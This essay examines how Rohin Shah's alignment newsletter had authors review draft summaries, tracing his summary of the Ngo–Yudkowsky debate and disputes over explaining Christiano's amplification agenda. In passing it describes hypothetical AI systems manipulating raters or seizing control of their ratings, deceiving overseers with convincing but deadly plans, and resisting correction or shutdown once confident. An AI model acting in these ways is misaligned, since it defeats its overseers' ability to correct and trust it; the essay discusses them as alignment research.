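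Claims that Shah rejected but didn't consider central are harder to trace. A paper might claim that a training method is safe and support this with an experiment, a mathematical argument and an analogy with how children learn. If Shah thought the analogy was mistaken, he would leave it out of the summary but keep the experiment, the mathematical argument and the claim about safety, which is central. The author might then approve the draft because every sentence in it is correct. But if the analogy had convinced the author, readers would get the conclusion without the author's main reason for it.

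An author who notices the missing analogy can't easily tell whether Shah disagreed with it or had no room for it, because a summary of a few paragraphs has to leave out most of a paper. Most authors would probably assume he had no room and not mention it.

Leaving out claims that a well-informed editor thinks are false helps readers who mainly want to learn about alignment, but is less helpful to readers who want to know what the author thinks. Under this rule, an author's approval is good evidence that the summary contains nothing the author rejects, but much weaker evidence that it contains what the author considers important.

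By 2021, Shah was choosing articles partly by how well they agreed with his own understanding of alignment, and he expected other researchers to choose quite a different set. Earlier, he had often skipped good work in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means to reason and pursue goals, because he found it hard to understand. The authors who reviewed his drafts had therefore mostly written things he understood and considered worthwhile. If he had summarized the work he skipped, those summaries would probably have needed more correction.

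### How authors came to see the drafts

In the 2019 retrospective, Shah asked how he could get more feedback. One reader said they rarely commented because most subscribers read the newsletter by email and would never see a comment on the website, and anyone who did see it might not care about the particular paper. The reader also seldom felt an urgent need to correct Shah, because he avoided strong criticism.

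The reader suggested that Shah create a separate forum post for each important paper, with his summary and opinion. The reader also said they would be more inclined to comment if they had "a chance to correct something before it went out to your email subscribers". Shah doubted that many other people would comment on the separate posts, but he thought the idea was worth trying. He agreed that a chance to correct things made sense and said he would think about how to arrange it.

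He settled on a simpler arrangement. If the original was a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, he commented on it with the text he intended to send out, labelled as a planned summary and often followed by a planned opinion. The author and anyone else following the discussion were likely to see it there. For work published elsewhere, he could email the draft to the authors. He had started posting drafts as comments by the second half of 2020 at the latest, and was still doing so in November 2021, when he summarised a debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky.

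#### A planned summary of Nguyen's post

One of these comments appeared under Nguyen's long summary of iterated amplification. In his planned two-sentence summary, Shah called the post an informal description of the full agenda for readers at all levels of technical expertise, and much more comprehensive than earlier descriptions. In his planned opinion, he praised Christiano's inline comments for showing readers which misunderstandings were probably common.

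Nguyen thanked him and added a reminder that Christiano had reviewed only the early part. Nguyen had thought the post already said this, but reread it and found that it wasn't clear.

Shah's draft was accurate, and Nguyen didn't dispute anything in it. But someone who read about a comprehensive description with clarifications from Christiano could easily assume that Christiano had checked all of it. Nguyen was well placed to see this, knowing exactly where Christiano's comments stopped. The exchange also exposed a weakness in Nguyen's own post. An author who reads a summary can learn what a careful reader took away from the original, and sometimes the original needs fixing.

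Nguyen's post was itself an explanation of Christiano's agenda, so Nguyen could confirm that Shah had described the post correctly, but not that the post described the agenda correctly. When a newsletter summarises someone else's summary of an agenda, that person's approval doesn't establish that the original summary was accurate.

#### A planned summary of a post about aeroplanes and brains

Another planned summary covered a post about how soon AI might match human abilities. The post criticises a common kind of argument for expecting a long wait. According to this argument, the brain has some important property that nobody knows how to give an AI, and evolution took a long time to produce it, so people will too. The post compares this with doubts someone might have had about flying machines before the Wright brothers. Nobody understood how birds soared or steered so well, but people built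 aeroplanes soon after their engines could produce as much power for their weight as bird muscle.

The original post includes an invented dialogue, a graph of engines and a discussion of what a better version of the argument would need. Shah's draft goes straight to the argument that the post criticises, then gives the reply that people often solve problems differently from evolution and so may never need the property in question.

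An author can check a draft like this in a minute or two. Checking Nguyen's text took far more work, and Christiano stopped before he was halfway through. Short summaries are therefore much more likely to get a complete review, but they leave out more that the author might have wanted to keep.

### What authors usually said

In his editorial policy, Shah wrote that he often gave authors a chance to comment on both the summary and the opinion. They were usually happy overall, but might have "some fairly specific nitpicks".

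Shah's summaries were much more accurate than Zhu's early drafts, which contained serious errors. Shah was probably a better summariser than most, since he had years of practice and had read far more alignment research than a newcomer. He also had an easier task, because he was condensing one article at a time rather than piecing together an agenda from posts written over several years. And he chose the articles, usually ones he understood and liked.

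The authors had reasons to be pleased that were unrelated to accuracy. Shah was bringing their work to hundreds of readers, and he had decided at the outset not to publish strong criticism of any particular piece of research. In 2019, he put such criticism in a private version of the newsletter for CHAI, and a script removed it from the public one. Authors who saw a draft of a public entry were therefore unlikely to find anything harsh in it. Shah recognised that by not saying everything he believed, he became more likely to give readers a wrong impression.

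He held back mainly because his criticism was often too strong or based on a misunderstanding. He estimated that talking to the authors would improve his negative impression of a paper or agenda about 90% of the time. He expected the same to be true for any summariser, because authors have a better sense of why their approach might be useful than they manage to put in writing. Two years later, he still found that talking to the authors "almost always" raised his opinion of a paper he felt lukewarm about.

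If the authors really did correct Shah's misunderstandings, even an expert often can't judge a paper fairly just by reading it carefully. But authors are also good at making their work sound promising, and it is awkward to keep thinking badly of a project while its author is explaining it. Shah's figure is an estimate, and it doesn't separate these effects.

If Shah could predict from this estimate that his opinion would rise, he should have raised it before talking to anyone, unless the rare disappointments were much larger than the usual improvements. A one-point rise in his rating 90% of the time would need a nine-point drop the other 10% of the time to balance it, which seems unlikely. Leaving out strong criticism was a rough way of making the adjustment in advance.

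Conversations with authors regularly changed Shah's mind, while authors mostly responded to his drafts with nitpicks. This is partly because the estimate for conversations concerns work he disliked, and he put less and less of that in the newsletter. A draft also invites a narrower response. An author who receives two paragraphs will look for mistakes in them, and may never mention the unwritten reasons for the project because nothing in the draft contradicts them. In a conversation, Shah could say that he didn't see the point of the work, and the author would have to explain it.

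### The worry about information cascades

Shah considered several ways the newsletter could do harm and thought only one, an information cascade, was important enough to discuss. In a cascade, people adopt a belief because others hold it, which makes it look better supported to the next person. Nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, so if it contained a mistaken claim, many researchers might believe it, notice that their colleagues believed it too, and become far too confident, even though they had all got it from the same email.

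He wasn't very worried. The newsletter covered so much that readers would forget most individual claims, so only big ideas that he repeated often could spread in this way. The clearest example was his opposition to the approach to AI safety associated with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but that approach was still popular among researchers after a year of the newsletter. He also doubted that established researchers would adopt a big idea just because others believed it, though they might give it too much weight.

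A reader thought the risk was very low because the newsletter made clear that Shah's opinions differed from the authors'. Shah replied that people often agree uncritically with journalists, and he was concerned about researchers doing the same with work outside their own area. The reader also argued that people in this field are unusually alert to cascades and so less likely to fall for them. Shah agreed that this helped and called it the main reason he wasn't too worried, though he wasn't confident it was enough.

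Because the opinions are labelled as Shah's, readers know to be cautious about them. They have less reason to be cautious about the summaries, which they take to be the author's own view, so author review helps most there. If Shah misreads a paper, the author can correct the mistake in the draft before hundreds of people open the email.

Author review is much less effective against mistakes that the author shares. In the post about aeroplanes and brains, the author imagined a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity, to show that powerful engines make flight possible even with crude designs. A commenter pointed out that a low centre of gravity doesn't make such a craft stable. The author added a correction and later named the example as their main regret about the post. If Shah had included the craft in a summary before the correction, the author would have had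 no reason to object, and readers who knew about the review might have trusted the example more.

Another reader caught that mistake, which is a reason to show drafts in public. An emailed draft reaches only people who already believe what the paper says. When Shah posted a draft as a comment, anyone who knew the subject could challenge it before it went out.

Neither method does much to check Shah's choice of articles, since the authors he passed over had no draft to comment on. In 2021 he advised readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work, partly because he often misjudged how important something was, even by his own standards. As a more direct remedy, the reader who had played down the risk of cascades proposed that two contributors write separate opinions on the same paper. But Shah wrote most of the newsletter himself and would have had trouble finding a second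 contributor.

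## One newsletter summary traced from draft to publication

On 6 November 2021, Shah emailed two researchers a planned summary of a debate they had held that September and asked them to check that he wasn't misrepresenting them. He added that a conversation is much harder to summarise accurately than a blog post or a paper. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* reproduces the draft and the replies to it, which would usually have stayed private. The final version appears in the Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #171* (2022), so anyone can check what the review changed.

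Yudkowsky and Ngo, who had once written summaries for the newsletter himself, debated in writing on the chat platform Discord, with Nate Soares of MIRI moderating. The transcript is long and winding. Yudkowsky thought that people would survive the arrival of AGI only if its first builders used it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. An AI capable of that would have to be very good at "consequentialist" planning, which means working out what different actions would lead to and choosing the ones that bring about a particular result, and it could use the same skill against people. Ngo hoped that AI could make a breakthrough in alignment research before it became that dangerous, because training it on scientific questions would give it little practice at seeking power. Yudkowsky compared this to training a system to drive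 red cars and expecting it to be unable to drive blue ones.

### Eight objections

Both men replied the same day. Between them, they objected to eight things in the draft.

| Shah's draft | Objection | Issue 171 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's "main argument" | Yudkowsky: he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions | His argument "in this dialogue" |
| Expect catastrophe "unless we find a way to constrain the goals towards which plans are aimed" | Yudkowsky: he doesn't think in these terms or rule out other kinds of solution | Expect catastrophe "by default" |
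| Yudkowsky finds it "plausible", though unlikely, that narrow AI could do alignment research safely | Yudkowsky: it is "just not plausible" | AI that helps enough to matter is almost certainly dangerous already |
| AI that only states plans "might be an improvement, but not a big one" | Yudkowsky: it is no significant improvement if the plans could save the world | Deleted |
| A plan can be dangerous even if no "agent" wanted its goal | Yudkowsky: this seems confused, and he would never put it that way | Deleted |
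| Ngo's hopes rest on "narrow AI" | Ngo: he means any AI without world-destroying intelligence and agency | AI "not of world-destroying intelligence and agency" |
| Narrow AI can't destroy the world, because people won't carry out destructive plans | Ngo: plenty of people would | Deleted |
| Systems could aim at properties of their plans and not at real-world outcomes | Ngo: the properties "aren't just about outcomes" | Ngo's wording, almost unchanged |

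Shah acted on all eight. In four cases he used the reviewer's wording, exactly or nearly. He deleted three passages and wrote a new sentence to replace the one about alignment research. He had tried out a version of the new sentence on Yudkowsky in an email of 8 November, but the log contains no reply, so it was published without any recorded approval.

Shah's record of eight out of eight shows that he took his reviewers seriously, but the summary may not have improved each time. An author can object to a sentence that is roughly right, and an explainer can satisfy the author by removing something readers needed.

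### Ngo's corrections

Ngo's three corrections made the summary more accurate. "Narrow AI" usually means a system that does one kind of task, such as playing chess, but Ngo was also thinking of oracles, which are general systems that answer questions. A reader of the draft would have thought he was relying on much more limited systems than he was.

The claim that people wouldn't carry out destructive plans was worse, because it made Ngo look naive. Shah had introduced it with "We might say", so he was probably supplying a reason he thought Ngo would accept.

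The correction about plans depends on the word "just". Suppose someone asks an AI to plan a hospital. The AI might aim for a plan that the managers can understand and stop at any stage, which is a property of the plan. In Shah's draft, the AI would aim at such properties and not at real-world outcomes, but a useful hospital plan also has to get patients treated. Ngo's wording allows the AI to aim at both.

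Ngo's correction about narrow AI also clarified his disagreement with Yudkowsky, though nobody had asked for that. In the draft, Ngo hoped that narrow AI could do alignment research, and Yudkowsky answered that it probably wouldn't become good enough. Yudkowsky could have been right without addressing Ngo's actual position. In the published version, Ngo hopes for help from AI that can't yet destroy the world, and Yudkowsky answers that any AI that helps enough to matter is almost certainly dangerous already. Readers can now see that the two disagree about whether AI becomes useful enough before it becomes too dangerous.

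Shah adopted only part of another suggestion from Ngo. Ngo didn't think that every AGI could destroy the world, since humans are general intelligences too. He thought it might be better to say that Yudkowsky was talking about some level of general intelligence that leads to destruction, and that Ngo was talking about systems below that level. Shah changed his description of Ngo's view but not of Yudkowsky's. In issue 171, he still describes Yudkowsky's view as one in which AI improves until it reaches AGI, "at which point either the world is destroyed" or somebody performs a pivotal act.

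Yudkowsky had described something less abrupt in the debate. He thought that an AGI with the intelligence of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. At best, he expected three months to two years in which the few groups with AGI could choose not to make it more powerful. So Ngo had spotted a weakness in the summary of Yudkowsky's view that Yudkowsky let pass. Perhaps Yudkowsky thought the sentence was close enough for a newsletter. But Ngo had also spent hours trying to find out exactly where Yudkowsky drew this line, so he was more likely to notice that it was missing.

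### Where "plausible" came from

Yudkowsky was firm that AI could not do alignment research safely. He wrote that asking for a safely weak system that can perform a world-saving task is almost always like asking for water that isn't wet. Ngo couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky was rejecting the idea or Shah's description of it. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the idea, and that he wouldn't presume to say whether Shah had summarised Ngo well.

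Shah explained that he had taken "plausible" from Yudkowsky, who had called something "among the more plausible advance-specified miracles we could get". Shah had understood this as a comment on Ngo's proposal. He now accepted that even a relatively plausible miracle is very unlikely. If one long shot has a 1% chance of succeeding and the others have a 0.1% chance, it is the most plausible of them but will still almost certainly fail.

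Neither of them mentioned that Yudkowsky hadn't been talking about alignment research, which was a bigger problem with the quotation. On 8 September, Ngo had asked how designing molecule-sized machines differs from predicting the shapes of proteins, which the AI system AlphaFold 2 could already do. The miracle Yudkowsky had in mind was an AI that became good at designing such machines without learning enough about the wider world to take people into account. Three days earlier, he had rated alignment research more dangerous than this kind of engineering, because it seemed to require an AI that could write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

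Shah may have got the sentence second-hand. He said it came from "the doc", and Soares had quoted it in a Google Doc on 12 September. Soares presented it as more or less Yudkowsky's response to the hope that relatively shallow AI would be enough to save the world, and warned that he might be taking it out of context. In that document, the sentence does look like a verdict on Ngo's general position.

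Removing "plausible" therefore corrected a mistake, and a larger one than it seems from the emails. Anyone with the transcript could have found it by looking up the sentence, but Yudkowsky didn't need to, because he knew he didn't believe what Shah had written.

### "An improvement, but not a big one"

The case for the next deletion is weaker. Ngo had proposed an AI that states plans and leaves people to carry them out. Yudkowsky objected to Shah's phrase "might be an improvement, but not a big one", arguing that there is no significant improvement if the plans are powerful enough to save the world. If the plans were too weak to do anything drastic, the AI would be about as useful as a rock.

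"Not a big improvement" and "not a significant improvement" are close in meaning, and Yudkowsky had been slightly more generous in September. Ngo had asked about an AI that makes plans only for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky thought such an AI, if anyone managed to build it, would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". Ngo wrote this up as "might be slightly safer", and Yudkowsky corrected a different phrase in the same paragraph but left that one alone. On 7 November, the day after objecting to Shah's version, Yudkowsky was in a group chat where Soares described the benefit of not executing plans as "not nothing, but very little". Soares was giving his own view, but it is almost exactly the one Shah had attributed to Yudkowsky.

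Shah could have kept the point and added the condition, such as by writing that this would help very little if the plans were powerful enough to save the world. By deleting the point, he left readers unable to tell whether Yudkowsky saw a small benefit or none. This mattered because, in the opinion printed below the summary, Shah based part of his optimism on approaches that don't solve the problem but raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes fatal. His example was an AI that only states plans. The deletion made the summary more acceptable to Yudkowsky but less informative about where he and Shah differed.

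The removal of the remark about there being no "agent" is harder to judge. Shah had written that a plan aimed at the wrong goal can be dangerous even if nothing wanted that goal. Yudkowsky would have avoided the word "agent", so removing it brought the summary closer to how he thinks. But he had made a similar point in the debate. He said he used to ask people to picture a paperclip-making AI as a malfunctioning time machine, with no mind, whose outputs happen to result in more paperclips. It is dangerous because it searches so effectively for ways to get paperclips. Readers of issue 171 still learn that "misaligned optimization" is dangerous, but they no longer get a plain warning that the danger doesn't require something with desires.

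#### A sentence they understood differently

Shah kept the statement that "It is the plan itself that is risky", which Yudkowsky had not objected to. Within a week of sending the draft, Shah realised he had misunderstood the idea. He had taken Yudkowsky to mean that any plan that could build molecular machines would be dangerous, whoever came up with it. This had seemed obviously false to him, since a well-meaning planner could produce a safe one. He now thought Yudkowsky meant that reading the plan first gives people no extra safety, because a superintelligence with bad goals would choose a plan that convinced its readers and killed everyone anyway.

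Soares may have contributed to the confusion. He had written in his notes of 12 September that a plan able to force history into a narrow path is in a sense scary "regardless of its source".

The draft fits both readings. In the opening, the fault lies in the plan, as Shah understood the argument at the time, while in the rest it lies in the misaligned process that produced the plan, as Yudkowsky believed. Yudkowsky presumably saw his own meaning in the passage and moved on. An author can only check what a sentence means to him, so he has no way of knowing that the explainer means something else by it. Shah published the opening unchanged in January, without the clearer explanation he had since worked out.

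### What role the argument played

Yudkowsky's first request was that people stop calling something his "main argument" unless he had called it that himself. He had made the same complaint about Ngo's summaries in September. Ngo had called consequentialism "the core concept" that people have trouble grasping, and Yudkowsky changed this to a concept that some people have had trouble grasping. He suspected that explainers exaggerate the importance of such ideas because it is comfortable to think of the other side as weirdly obsessed with them.

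On 6 November, Yudkowsky also wrote a note for the top of the transcript, asking readers to replace phrases like "Eliezer's main reply is" with "Eliezer replied that". He explained that "replied that" reports what a reader has seen, while "main reply is" is often a mistaken guess about his state of mind. He added that similar requests later in the transcript hadn't worked. His corrections to Ngo's summaries had evidently not stopped Shah from making the same mistake two months later.

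The new wording, "in this dialogue", is certainly true and made the summary more cautious, but it gave readers less information, and Shah wanted to give them more. On 8 November, he asked Yudkowsky what purpose the argument served. It might be one of several independent arguments, so that refuting it would hardly matter. It might be Yudkowsky's main argument, with some emphases chosen for Ngo, so that a good refutation would change his view a lot. Or it might be something he rarely thought about that happened to come up. Shah also wanted to know what the main argument was, if there was one.

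If a pessimist has three independent arguments for catastrophe, each of which would give it a 70% chance on its own, together they give about 97%, and refuting one only lowers this to 91%. A pessimist with a single argument might stop worrying if someone refuted it. Anyone planning to argue with Yudkowsky would want to know which kind of pessimist he was, much as Yudkowsky wanted to know how far Christiano endorsed Zhu's FAQ before putting work into criticising it.

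The log contains no direct answer. Ngo had asked a similar question in September, about what role consequentialism played if it wasn't very central, and no reply follows his comment either. Yudkowsky did give some hints. He told Ngo that he had just one view of intelligence and argued for whichever parts people were obstinate about. On 7 November, he said the basic difference between his gloom and other people's optimism was that they hadn't allowed for the predictable disappointments of early ideas in a hard field.

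These remarks suggest that refuting the argument in the newsletter wouldn't have cheered him up much. But that is an inference about his state of mind, and he had asked people to stop making those. Shah had told him that he would write "in this particular dialogue" if he got no better answer, and he more or less did.

### The sentence about goals

Shah summarized Yudkowsky as arguing that developers select AI systems that can do impressive things, but that this selection "does not constrain the goals" of the systems' plans. According to this argument, most goals would give an AI reasons to survive and seek power, which would lead to human extinction. In the draft, Shah concluded that people should expect a catastrophe unless they find a way to constrain the goals.

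Yudkowsky objected that this conclusion ruled out "huge sections of the solution space". For instance, limiting how hard an AI searches for a plan might make it safer, whatever goal the plan serves. He listed one such idea the next day, though he didn't think ideas like it could save the world. His replacement wording, "by default", leaves every possible solution open.

Yudkowsky had insisted on the same phrase in September, when Ngo wrote that an AI's search process "is so general". Yudkowsky changed this to "is by default so general", explaining that survival might depend on people doing hard things that don't happen by default. The new conclusion in issue 171 is therefore more accurate and more cautious than the old one. It keeps his pessimism but drops a claim he didn't hold about what would save people.

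But the earlier sentence about selection also talks about constraining goals, wording that Yudkowsky had just said wasn't his. Shah noticed this and asked whether he should change that sentence too and, if so, to what, since something like it seemed crucial to the argument. No reply appears in the log, and Shah published the sentence unchanged.

Yudkowsky's silence probably had little to do with whether he agreed. He had spent much of that weekend answering Shah's questions in the chat, and on 7 November he complained that the conversation now had "Pending Replies instead of Scheduled Work Hours". Shah's email arrived the next day with more questions.

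The sentence is too strong if taken literally. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that when you optimise hard for one thing, you get "contextual correlates" of it. Evolution, for example, selected our ancestors for having surviving descendants, and they ended up liking sweet food, which helped them survive where sugar was scarce. Selection constrained what they wanted, though it didn't make them want descendants above all else.

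He returned to the subject on 21 February 2022, according to the dated copy of Shah and Yudkowsky, because he was unhappy that the conversations were ending with a major question unanswered. Issue 171 had been out for about a month by then. He gave two kinds of reason to expect misaligned goals, one of which develops the point about correlates. Training produces goals that happen to fit what the developers want in the training environment, but the AI's abilities carry over much better than that fit does when it becomes more powerful and faces new situations. For example, people now build Moon rockets without caring much about maximising their genetic fitness.

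The other reason does not appear in Shah's summary. If people train an AI by rating its behaviour, their ratings will contain systematic errors. An AI that learned exactly what earns a high rating would learn that it can get one by manipulating the raters or taking control of the ratings. Yudkowsky thinks the result would therefore be fatal even if selection constrained the AI's goal perfectly.

A safer sentence would have been "Selection doesn't reliably produce the goals developers want." This covers both reasons and is no longer than the original. Shah had asked the right question, and he could easily have made the change if he had received an answer.

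### Passages that drew no comment

Ngo also proposed constraining an AI's reasoning and having it aim at certain properties of its plans. In Shah's draft, Yudkowsky replied that both were certainly possible, but difficult because they tend to weaken consequentialist reasoning, and that the first AGI would probably not look like that. Yudkowsky didn't comment on this reply, and Shah published it unchanged.

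Here Yudkowsky probably did agree. In September he had told Ngo that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could build a superintelligence that thinks two plus two is five. On 7 November, Ngo recalled that whenever he had asked Yudkowsky if he thought something was impossible, Yudkowsky had said it was possible but really hard. Yudkowsky added, "to do correctly on your first try when a failed attempt kills you."

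That condition is missing from the newsletter. In the debate, Yudkowsky had said he expects everyone to die because people can't do certain dangerous things correctly on the very first try, before easier and deadlier technology spreads. Shah's mention of careless actors covered the spread of the technology, but he left out the need to succeed on the first try. Soares pointed out the same gap when Shah restated MIRI's views in the chat. Without the first-try condition, readers may take "difficult" to mean ordinary engineering difficulty, which people overcome by trial and error. Both reviewers had seen the draft, and neither asked Shah to add the condition.

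Shah's own opinion also went out almost exactly as he had drafted it. He changed "narrow AI" to "non-scary AI", extending Ngo's correction to a passage that Ngo hadn't commented on. But he still wrote that whether such AI could do better alignment research seemed like "a major crux" of the disagreement. Yudkowsky had taken up that remark on 6 November and asked how such AI would help in practice. Shah gave examples, such as an AI that labels the parts of a neural network so that people can understand how it works. After some discussion, he said that this was "not in fact the crux of disagreement", and the next day he named the difficulty of alignment instead. His reviewers had no reason to correct his opinion, and he seems not to have revisited it himself.

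Shah didn't tell readers of issue 171 that Yudkowsky and Ngo had checked the summary. He mentioned only that other people had summarised the debate with different emphases. This was consistent with Soares's advice to Ngo in September to label summaries as summaries and not as endorsed by Yudkowsky. Readers could learn about the review when MIRI published the emails at the end of February, about five weeks after the issue came out. The introduction to the emails includes a note that Shah had since revised the summary, but no description of his changes.

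## What happened when originator and explainer disagreed

Shah acted on all eight objections to his newsletter draft, including those he might have disputed. Other explainers kept their wording and printed the objection beside it, gave their reading a different name, or kept asking questions, and some never found out whether they had been right.

### Yudkowsky on exact imitation

Yudkowsky's critique of iterated amplification, *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, appeared in March 2018 with Christiano's replies directly below the passages they answer. Yudkowsky warns that he doesn't claim he can pass Christiano's Ideological Turing Test and may be criticising a "straw misunderstanding". Christiano largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of the difficulties, "though not his account of my current beliefs".

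The most important of those beliefs concerned imitation. Yudkowsky starts from a problem with training an AI by rewarding good results. If developers reward an AI for writing a program that solves Rubik's Cubes, they can easily test whether the program works, but not whether it also does something else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem, because the developers can check for X but want X and nothing more.

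Yudkowsky thought Christiano meant to avoid the problem by having AI systems imitate people exactly. On this reading, a perfect copy of a decent programmer who was asked for a Rubik's Cube solver wouldn't hide a transmitter in it, because the programmer wouldn't. Yudkowsky may have got this impression partly from Cotra's summary, which he cited, and in which the trained agent behaves as the human would have.

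He found the idea exciting but didn't think it could work, because imitating someone perfectly is harder than outperforming them. For example, building a program that beats the old Go master Shusaku is easier than building one whose play a scholar can't tell from his. A perfect imitation of a human would therefore take a superintelligence, and developers would need a way to trust it before they could begin. If they settled for an imperfect imitation, they might lose the protection. A copy of Christiano that was only a little less clever would probably be safe, but one that was only good enough to fool a human judge might do anything the judge couldn't detect.

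Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the problem but wasn't plausible, and he had never relied on it. He hoped that a smarter overseer could examine the reasoning of the AI in training and spot hidden side effects, an approach he called informed oversight. He also wanted techniques for finding the situations where an AI is most likely to behave badly, or for proving that it won't. The AI might still learn by imitation, but he wanted a clumsy imitator to be incompetent rather than dangerous.

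Yudkowsky ended with a list of things he would have to believe before he took a practical interest in Christiano's scheme, mostly about whether imperfect imitations can be good enough. Christiano said that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if somebody persuaded him that either informed oversight or reliability was impossible. A critic who knows this will attack different parts of the plan than one who has read only Yudkowsky's list. The second critic might spend a year proving that AI can't imitate people perfectly, which Christiano already believed.

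They also disagreed about Christiano's suggestion, in an earlier conversation, to train a million different predictors of human behaviour in the hope that at least one would be honest, and to discard those that made bad predictions. Yudkowsky estimated that this could take 14 million samples, each requiring a person to think for a day, or about 38,000 years of thinking in total. Christiano guessed that the true number was much smaller, but he had become pessimistic about the idea anyway. He said he had only offered it as one possible approach when Yudkowsky asked how anyone could solve the problem. When someone offers an idea in conversation just to show that a problem isn't hopeless, the listener can easily remember it as the plan.

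Both men thought the dispute mattered for what researchers should work on. Yudkowsky believed the scheme could produce a safe, powerful AI only if somebody already had an aligned superintelligence. Christiano believed MIRI's more theoretical research would run into most of the same difficulties later, and that working on it now looked like "procrastinating on the key difficulties".

Yudkowsky published his text basically unedited, so the misreading is still there with the correction underneath. Christiano had the last word on imitation, but readers have to combine the two accounts themselves, and not all of them can. One reader who commented under Wei Dai's list of confusions was still unsure whether people expected IDA to be safe because it starts from human imitation, because corrigibility is self-correcting, or because researchers will invent techniques for the worst cases. The reader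 thought Yudkowsky had assumed the answer was imitation and Christiano had pointed to the worst-case techniques, but wasn't certain of having understood the exchange.

### A different name for the misreading

A team at DeepMind also associated amplification with imitation. In 2018 the team published an agenda based on recursive reward modelling, in which people train AI assistants to help them judge the work of more capable AI systems. While developing it, the team thought amplification was something quite different. After consulting Christiano and the researcher Andreas Stuhlmüller, they called the method they had thought of as amplification "imitating expert reasoning".

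This was a sensible solution. The team could still compare their proposal with the method they had imagined, which was worth discussing regardless of who thought of it, and readers wouldn't blame Christiano for that method's weaknesses. But while the new name made clear that the method was not amplification, it didn't help readers understand what amplification was.

The team members themselves still weren't sure what amplification was. When someone asked one of them how the two agendas were related, the team member admitted to not being entirely sure. The team member now understood amplification as a broad framework for training AI with a human in the loop. It seemed to include recursive reward modelling, AlphaGo, and debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The team member couldn't see what it excluded, and passed the question to Christiano.

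Christiano agreed that the framework was very general, since it covers any method that alternates amplification with distillation. Recursive reward modelling fits this description, though he understood that the team had arrived at it mostly independently. Debate doesn't obviously fit, but he expected either both approaches to work or neither. He also said the human wasn't essential, since the process might start from a simple program for corrigible reasoning. The team had therefore begun with too narrow an idea of amplification and, even after talking to him, replaced it with one that was slightly too broad.

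Credit was also at stake. If nearly every training method counts as amplification, other people's inventions start to look like examples of Christiano's idea. He said he had meant the concept mainly as a tool for analysis, not as "flag planting", or claiming territory. He thought he had probably been naive to expect people to keep the two apart, and hoped he hadn't made it much harder for others to get the credit they deserved.

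### Wei Dai's list of answers

Wei Dai dealt with misreadings by asking about them, often in long comment threads, and then collecting the answers. *List of resolved confusions about IDA* includes one of Wei Dai's own mistakes, about corrigibility. Wei Dai had thought that being corrigible to someone meant acting on that person's short-term preferences, in Christiano's sense of what the person would want in the near term after long reflection. In fact, acting on those preferences is a way to achieve corrigibility. It works because people probably want to be able to correct their AI, so an AI that does what they want will let them.

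The difference matters because this link can fail. Suppose a shopkeeper has an AI that orders her stock. The AI knows she wants to be able to overrule it, but it is trying to follow the preferences she would have after much more thought, and it may wrongly conclude that on reflection she would rather not interfere. It will then resist her corrections while believing that it is serving her. Another entry on the list covers this danger. Someone who equated corrigibility with short-term preferences could easily overlook it, because the AI would still be corrigible by that definition.

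In a different entry, Wei Dai corrects the usual description of IDA as producing an AI that is corrigible to its user. Citing a comment and a workshop talk by Christiano, Wei Dai says the AI would instead try to satisfy a mixture of preferences from the user, the developer, and even law enforcement or other government agencies. If the shopkeeper asked her AI to remove a restriction the developer had built in, it would probably refuse. Wei Dai calls the phrase "corrigible to the user" very misleading. Here the questions revealed a problem with how people presented the agenda, which an explainer would have repeated by using the standard phrase.

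Wei Dai made the final decision on what went into the list, but warned that some of the confusions might remain and invited readers to follow the links and judge for themselves. In the comments, Wei Dai mentioned a conversation about how odd it is to summarise a debate you took part in. A participant who summarises an open dispute will be tempted to favour one side. This is less of a problem for a list of resolved confusions, because someone who admits to a misunderstanding has little to gain by distorting the answer.

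Not everyone considered the entries resolved. In one of them, Wei Dai notes that Christiano no longer treats "short-term preferences" and "narrow preferences" as the same thing. A reader asked for definitions of both, and suggested that an AI following narrow preferences would do what you told it even if you would change your mind after more thought. Another reader replied that Christiano had used "narrow preferences" by accident in one post without meaning to introduce it as a term, and that "narrow" properly described a kind of value learning. The first reader then asked what to call the preferences that a person actually states, and was told that Christiano's term was "preferences-as-elicited". The reader found it odd that the ideal had a shorter name than the common failure.

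Another reader questioned the entry on distillation, in which Wei Dai had described it as reinforcement learning. The reader quoted an older post in which Christiano preferred to combine reinforcement learning with imitation, and a passage from Zhu's FAQ in which imitation gets the new agent started and reinforcement learning provides most of the safety. The FAQ included a note of Christiano's approval, and the entry came from Wei Dai's discussions with him. The reader asked whether Christiano had changed his mind or Wei Dai had left out a minor ingredient.

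### Soares and Shah on a paper from 2015

In the November 2021 conversations that Shah and Yudkowsky published, one disagreement about a summary was never fully resolved. It began with the word "corrigibility". On 6 November, Yudkowsky argued that corrigibility is "anti-natural", meaning roughly that it conflicts with the kind of thinking that makes an AI powerful. Shah doubted this because of a design called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A CIRL agent tries to maximise what people value but starts out unsure what that is, so it asks them questions, learns from their behaviour, and is careful about irreversible actions.

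Yudkowsky replied that this wasn't corrigibility. A CIRL agent accepts corrections only while it has something to learn from them. Once it is confident that it knows what people want, it won't let them switch it off, and if its designers made a mistake in how it learns, it will be confident and wrong. He wanted corrigibility for that situation. As the person who had invented the concept and chosen the word from several suggestions, he said it referred to whatever keeps an AI from wanting to kill its makers after they failed to build it exactly right.

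Shah apologised for the miscommunication. He and his colleagues at CHAI had been treating MIRI's concept of corrigibility and Christiano's as completely separate, and he had fallen out of the habit of distinguishing them. But Yudkowsky looked at Christiano's post on corrigibility and thought Christiano meant roughly the same thing as he did, unless Yudkowsky was "reading my own face into those clouds". Christiano, who could have told them what he meant, wasn't part of the conversation.

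By the next morning, Shah had decided that everyone had meant much the same thing. He then wrote that the purpose of a 2015 MIRI paper on corrigibility was to check whether an AI could be corrigible and also maximise expected utility. Maximising expected utility means always choosing the action with the best average outcome according to a fixed set of values.

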